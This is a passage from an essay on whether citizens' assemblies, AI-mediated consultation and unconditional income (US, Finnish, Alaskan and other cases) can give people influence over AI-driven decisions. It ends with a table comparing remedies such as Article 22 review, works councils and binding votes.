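Governments sometimes invite a randomly chosen group of citizens to study a question for several weekends and make recommendations. Belgium held such a citizens' assembly on AI in 2024, with 60 members, but it could only advise. Assemblies on other subjects suggest that their effect depends heavily on what the government does with the recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and the government put the question to a binding referendum, which passed with 66 percent of the vote. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate assembly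 "without filter", but his government weakened or rejected many of them. At their last meeting, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Like the students in Folger's experiments, they had spoken at length and then had reason to think that nobody had listened.

AI could allow far more people to take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways. In one, the participant argued with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf. In the last, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget.

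People rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 when they argued for themselves, 6.9 when they had an agent, and 6.1 under the single system. By these ratings, having an agent closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap between the single system and arguing for oneself. By the researchers' main questionnaires, it closed 68 percent of that gap and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. No participant discussed anything with another human, so we can't tell from the study how agents compare with a real meeting.

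The experiment also found that some agents had more influence than others. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent moved the budget further towards the wishes of the person it represented if it wrote longer messages or was less cooperative, and agents running on one company's model had more influence than the rest. This could create a new kind of inequality, in which people get more of what they want if they have better software or are willing to tell it to be stubborn. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the budgets were an exercise that nobody had to carry out.

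People can also feel heard without gaining any influence. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) gave 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle an AI tool that finds and summarises other people's comments at city council meetings. The share who agreed that their own voice is heard in local government rose from 28 percent before they used the tool to 46 percent afterwards. The councils had not changed anything in the meantime, and the residents had only read other people's comments.

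The residents may have realised that their neighbours were already making their case, which would be a good reason to feel better represented. But a council could also use such a tool to make people feel heard while it ignored them. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to record what councils do with the comments as well as how residents feel.

### What $1,000 a month changed

The largest American experiment on income and politics found that money alone hardly affects political attitudes. Nonprofit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Sam Altman is one of the funders of OpenResearch, which ran the study.

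According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the extra money made no significant difference to voting, party loyalty, opinions on policy, trust in institutions or support for democracy. The researchers checked voting against official records. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* rules out an effect of income on voting as large as that gap would suggest. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards their state's governor, perhaps because they were in a better mood, although the governor had nothing to do with the payments. There were also signs that recipients valued work more.

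The money did not increase people's support for the political system or their participation in politics. In interviews, people in both groups who avoided politics described it as divisive and exhausting, problems that $1,000 a month does not fix.

However, the participants knew that the money did not come from the government and would stop after three years. Most had not lost a career to AI. A permanent state payment that compensated people for such a loss could affect them differently.

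In 2017 and 2018, the Finnish state gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. Other unemployed people got about the same amount, but had to look for work and lost the benefit when they found it. *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, by Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, used official records to compare the two groups' turnout in the April 2017 local elections. Turnout was 36 percent in the comparison group and about 3 percentage points higher among recipients, though this difference could be due to chance. Among people who vote only sometimes, the difference was 6 to 8 points, and a gap of about 5 points remained in the 2019 national election, after the payments had ended.

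Recipients also trusted parliament and politicians more, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. This evidence is weaker because only 28 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey.

Only recipients who found a job received more money than they otherwise would have, so most were no richer than before. Turnout seemed to rise among those who stayed unemployed but not among those who found work, although the difference between the two groups was uncertain. If the difference is real, people were responding to how the state treated them, since they no longer had to prove every month that they deserved the money. Lind and Tyler would have expected this, and it suggests that an income may restore some trust if it comes without suspicion, even if it leaves people no richer.

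Evidence on whether payments win support for a particular government is mixed. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito (2011) compared families just above and just below the income limit for a cash programme for poor households in Uruguay. Those who received money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. In Mexico, Ana De La O (2013) found that a similar programme won votes for the party in power, but Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera (2020) re-examined the data and found no such effect.

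### Whether good living standards are enough

People might still accept rule by AI systems if it kept them prosperous for long enough. The citizens Hibbing and Theiss-Morse described do not want to spend their free time on politics. In Devine's study of the eurozone, people's trust in parliament depended much more on how they expected the economy to do than on who controlled it. Three years of extra income from a charity is a poor test of how people might respond to a lifetime of security, good health care and free time.

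Singapore is probably the best example of a government that has kept support by delivering results. The same party has governed since 1959, with limited room for opposition, while the country became one of the richest in the world. But Singaporeans do vote, and in 2011, amid anger about housing costs and immigration, the ruling party's share of the vote fell to 60 percent, its lowest since independence. The government then built more public housing, tightened immigration and cut ministers' pay. Even in Singapore, voters could use elections to show the government what had gone wrong and give it a reason to respond.

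Oil states offer some support for Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people who depend on an income may be unable to protect it. In late 2010, Iran began paying nearly every resident 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $40. It kept the amount the same for years while prices rose many times over, so the payment lost most of its value without the government having to announce a cut.

Voters can resist such losses, but they don't always succeed, even when they have access to courts and a shared interest in the payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers could decide the amount annually. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but lawmakers have usually paid less than the original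 formula would give, partly because paying in full would have meant cutting schools or raising taxes.

This is a serious objection to offering an income instead of a say, though not to offering both. A payment to everyone gives a very large group of voters a reason to defend it, as state pensions have done. The danger is greatest if the money comes from a company or a foreign government, which the recipients cannot vote out.

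### Which exclusion each remedy addresses

The plumber had no influence over the decision to refuse her, the lending rules or the bank's choice to use an AI system. Most remedies address only one or two of these.

| Remedy | Her own case | The rules | Whether AI decides at all | Who can set the result aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Article 22 | A human must reconsider it | No | Partly, by restricting decisions without a human | The reviewer, who may uphold the refusal |
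| Explanation under Article 86 | Reasons only | No | No | The bank, which need not change anything |
| Worker seats on boards | No | A minority vote | A minority vote | Shareholders |
| German works council | Some protection for staff, for example in dismissals | Yes, on matters such as monitoring | Sometimes | Neither side alone, on matters that need agreement |
| Binding public vote | No | Yes, if on the ballot | Yes, if on the ballot | A later parliament, in many countries |
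| Citizens' assembly or online consultation | No | Advice | Advice | Whoever asked for it |
| Unconditional income | No | No | No | Whoever pays it |

An income can make the three exclusions easier to bear without reducing any of them. With $1,000 a month, the plumber might replace her van without a loan, and a driver who dislikes an app's rules could afford to quit. In Hirschman's terms, money makes exit easier, provided there is a better alternative.

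Those in power have the most reason to avoid the remedies that give people the most influence. A company can publish explanations or hold a consultation without risking its plans, but a works council or a binding vote might block those plans. Experiments have mostly tested giving people a say in small decisions that the organisers were happy to hand over. Nobody has yet randomly assigned some towns a binding vote on whether their benefits office uses AI, then followed the people the office turned down.

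An income can also exclude people in a new way if software decides who is entitled to it, as happened under Robodebt. A government that pays everyone the same amount avoids most of these decisions, because it has no incomes to check and far fewer claims to refuse.
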